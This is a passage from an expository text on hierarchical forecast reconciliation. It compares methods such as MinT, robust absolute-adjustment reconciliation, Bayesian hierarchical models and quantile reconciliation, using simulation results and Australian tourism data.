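*Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* proposes leaving poor base forecasts out of the calculation, as in the last column of the table on bias. The method still produces reconciled forecasts for every series, using the remaining base forecasts. In simulations and in tests on Australian tourism and employment data, this improved accuracy most at the higher levels, at longer horizons and when the forecasting models were wrong. It also made the choice of covariance estimate matter less. But the forecaster has to identify the poor forecasts from past data, and a model that did badly in the past may not do so in future.

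Another fix avoids covariances by averaging simpler reconciled forecasts. Hollyman and colleagues proposed taking one level at a time, holding its forecasts fixed, and adjusting the component forecasts so that they add up to the fixed ones. Components with more variable errors get larger adjustments. Repeating this for each level gives several sets of coherent forecasts, and their average is also coherent.

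Hollyman and colleagues found that this beat MinT, but Di Fonzo and Girolimetto pointed out that it had also used two kinds of component forecast, exponential smoothing and a simple average of past values for the same month. They repeated the comparison with the same component forecasts for every method. The table shows the average reduction in MSE relative to base forecasts from exponential smoothing, for all 525 series over horizons of 1 to 12 months.

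| Reconciliation method | Exponential smoothing (%) | Seasonal averages (%) | Mean of both results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinT, variances only | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| MinT, shrunken covariances | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Average over levels | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

MinT with shrunken covariances was the best method when all the component forecasts came from exponential smoothing, and averaging over levels was the best when the forecaster used both exponential smoothing and seasonal averages. Adding the seasonal averages improved every method, even though on their own they had a 2% higher MSE than exponential smoothing. The choice of base forecasts therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of reconciliation method.

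Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, tried to stop one bad forecast from spoiling the others. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared adjustments, so it tends to make many small changes rather than one large one. Their most successful version minimises the sum of the absolute adjustments instead. Suppose a company sells products A and B in two stores, and its forecasts are 30 for A in each store, 20 for B in each store, 40 for B overall and 100 for total sales. These are consistent, but its forecast for A overall is 80 when it should be 60. Minimising the absolute adjustments changes only the 80, to 60. Least squares changes it to 69.5, and also raises the forecast of total sales to 105.7 and lowers the overall forecast for B to 36.2.

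Wang and colleagues tested the method on tourism data divided by geography. The table shows the change in root mean squared error relative to base forecasts from exponential smoothing, for forecasts one and six months ahead.

| Method | Australia, 1 and 6 months (%) | States, 1 and 6 months (%) | Regions, 1 and 6 months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +3.1, +1.7 | +2.7, +4.1 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Least squares | −0.5, −0.4 | −0.5, −0.4 | −1.3, −1.0 |
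| MinT, shrunken covariances | −6.3, +9.3 | −9.1, +16.8 | −11.4, +0.1 |
| Absolute adjustments, equal weights | −1.6, −1.7 | −1.8, −1.9 | −5.0, −5.8 |

MinT was by far the best method one month ahead but the worst six months ahead. This may be because it estimated the covariances from one-month errors and assumed that they had the same pattern at six months. But Di Fonzo and Girolimetto found that its gains lasted up to 12 months in a larger version of the same data, so MinT does not always do badly at longer horizons.

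The robust method's gains were smaller but steadier, and they depended on giving every series equal weight. When Wang and colleagues minimised absolute adjustments with shrunken covariances instead, the one-month error for Australia more than doubled. In their simulations with 180 observations, MinT using all the covariances reduced the error by 0.5% with 10 components but increased it by 5.6% with 50. Minimising absolute adjustments with equal weights reduced the error by 2.3% to 2.6% throughout.

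Nugteren and colleagues build the hierarchy into the estimation. Their Bayesian model assumes that related series have similar coefficients, so the estimates for a series with little data also draw on data from the others. The model penalises forecasts that do not add up across the hierarchy but still allows them, and it lets the forecaster give more weight to the data at a chosen level. In simulations, using information from related series reduced a scaled measure of forecast error by 3.8% with 10 observations per series, 1.1% with 20 and 0.2% with 50.

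Giving a level more weight did not reliably improve its forecasts. With 50 observations, Nugteren and colleagues found that the root mean squared error for the total was 12.50 when they modelled each series separately, 12.85 with the hierarchical model and its stronger penalty, and 12.94 when they also gave the total more weight. Giving the components more weight instead reduced their average error slightly, from 5.81 to 5.79. Nugteren and colleagues explain that their model described the total less well than the components, so extra weight on the total's data reinforced a worse model. They also report better accuracy for Australian tourism. Their approach is most promising when series are short or when measurement error keeps the recorded data from adding up exactly. In their simulations of data with such errors, it slightly outperformed MinT.

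### When the forecasts are quantiles

A company deciding how much stock to hold may need a high quantile of sales instead of the average, such as the 95th percentile, which sales have only a 5% chance of exceeding. Hu and Kang (2026) show in *Coherence is not enough* that such forecasts generally do not add up, even when every possible outcome in the underlying distribution does.

Suppose two products have independent, normally distributed sales, each with a standard deviation of 10 units. The 95th percentile is 16.4 units above average for each product, and these two figures add up to 32.9 before rounding. For total sales, it is only 23.3 units above average, because the two products are unlikely to have very high sales at the same time. If a forecaster adjusts the three percentiles until they add up, the results are no longer the 95th percentiles of the coherent distribution.

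The result therefore depends on whether a forecaster reconciles the whole distribution and then reads off the percentile for the total, or reads off the percentiles first and then reconciles them. Hu and Kang compared the two orders on Australian tourism, using the bottom-up method and forecasts made at 28 dates. The median difference between the two versions of the national 95th percentile was 159.9% of the width of the reconciled 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. About 18 independent components of equal size would produce a difference that large.

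The best forecast also depends on how errors are penalized. In the tourism data, forecasts based on averages and forecasts based on quantiles switched rank when Hu and Kang replaced squared error with an inventory loss, which penalizes shortages and surpluses by different amounts.

Another of their examples shows how reconciliation can mislead a decision-maker. Two stores have average demand of 40 and 60, but the company has only 85 units to divide between them. Demand at the smaller store is more variable, with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, and a shortage there costs 9 per unit, compared with 1.5 at the larger store. Any surplus costs 1 per unit. Adjusting the averages in proportion to their variances, as MinT would if the total were certain and the errors independent, gives the stores 28 and 57 units, with an expected loss of 144. The best division is about 51 and 34 units,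 with an expected loss of 91. Reconciliation takes more from the store whose demand is less certain, which here is also the store where running out costs more.

### Which data to estimate on

Reconciliation starts from already estimated base forecasts, so it can only partly answer the question that divided Grunfeld and Griliches from Orcutt. In the earlier example, a company's product A persists at a rate of 0.9 and draws customers from product B with a delay. The table adds MinT to the earlier one-step MSEs for total sales, assuming known coefficients and covariances. MinT combines the direct forecast with the separate forecasts of A and B.

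| Effect of A on B's next sales | Separate forecasts, added up | Direct forecast | MinT | Joint forecast of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.3 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| −0.6 | 2.69 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| −0.9 | 3.26 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the top row, the component data contain everything that matters, as Orcutt would have expected, and MinT gives all the weight to the separate forecasts. In the bottom row, the separate equations leave out an important influence, as Grunfeld and Griliches warned, and MinT gives all the weight to the direct forecast. The company doesn't need to know in advance which case applies if it has enough data to estimate the weights.

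In the middle rows, MinT is more accurate than both forecasts it combines but less accurate than the joint forecast. At an effect of −0.3, it recovers only about half of the accuracy that the company loses by forecasting each series from its own past. An equation for total sales that included A's past sales would recover all of it without reconciliation. The company would still have to decide whether it had enough data to estimate that equation well.

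Reconciliation also does little to help estimate the effect of a policy such as a tax change, which was one of Orcutt's reasons for wanting component data. MinT adjusts forecasts without re-estimating the equations behind them. If those equations give the wrong response to a tax, the reconciled forecasts can be more accurate on average and still be a poor guide to the tax's effect.
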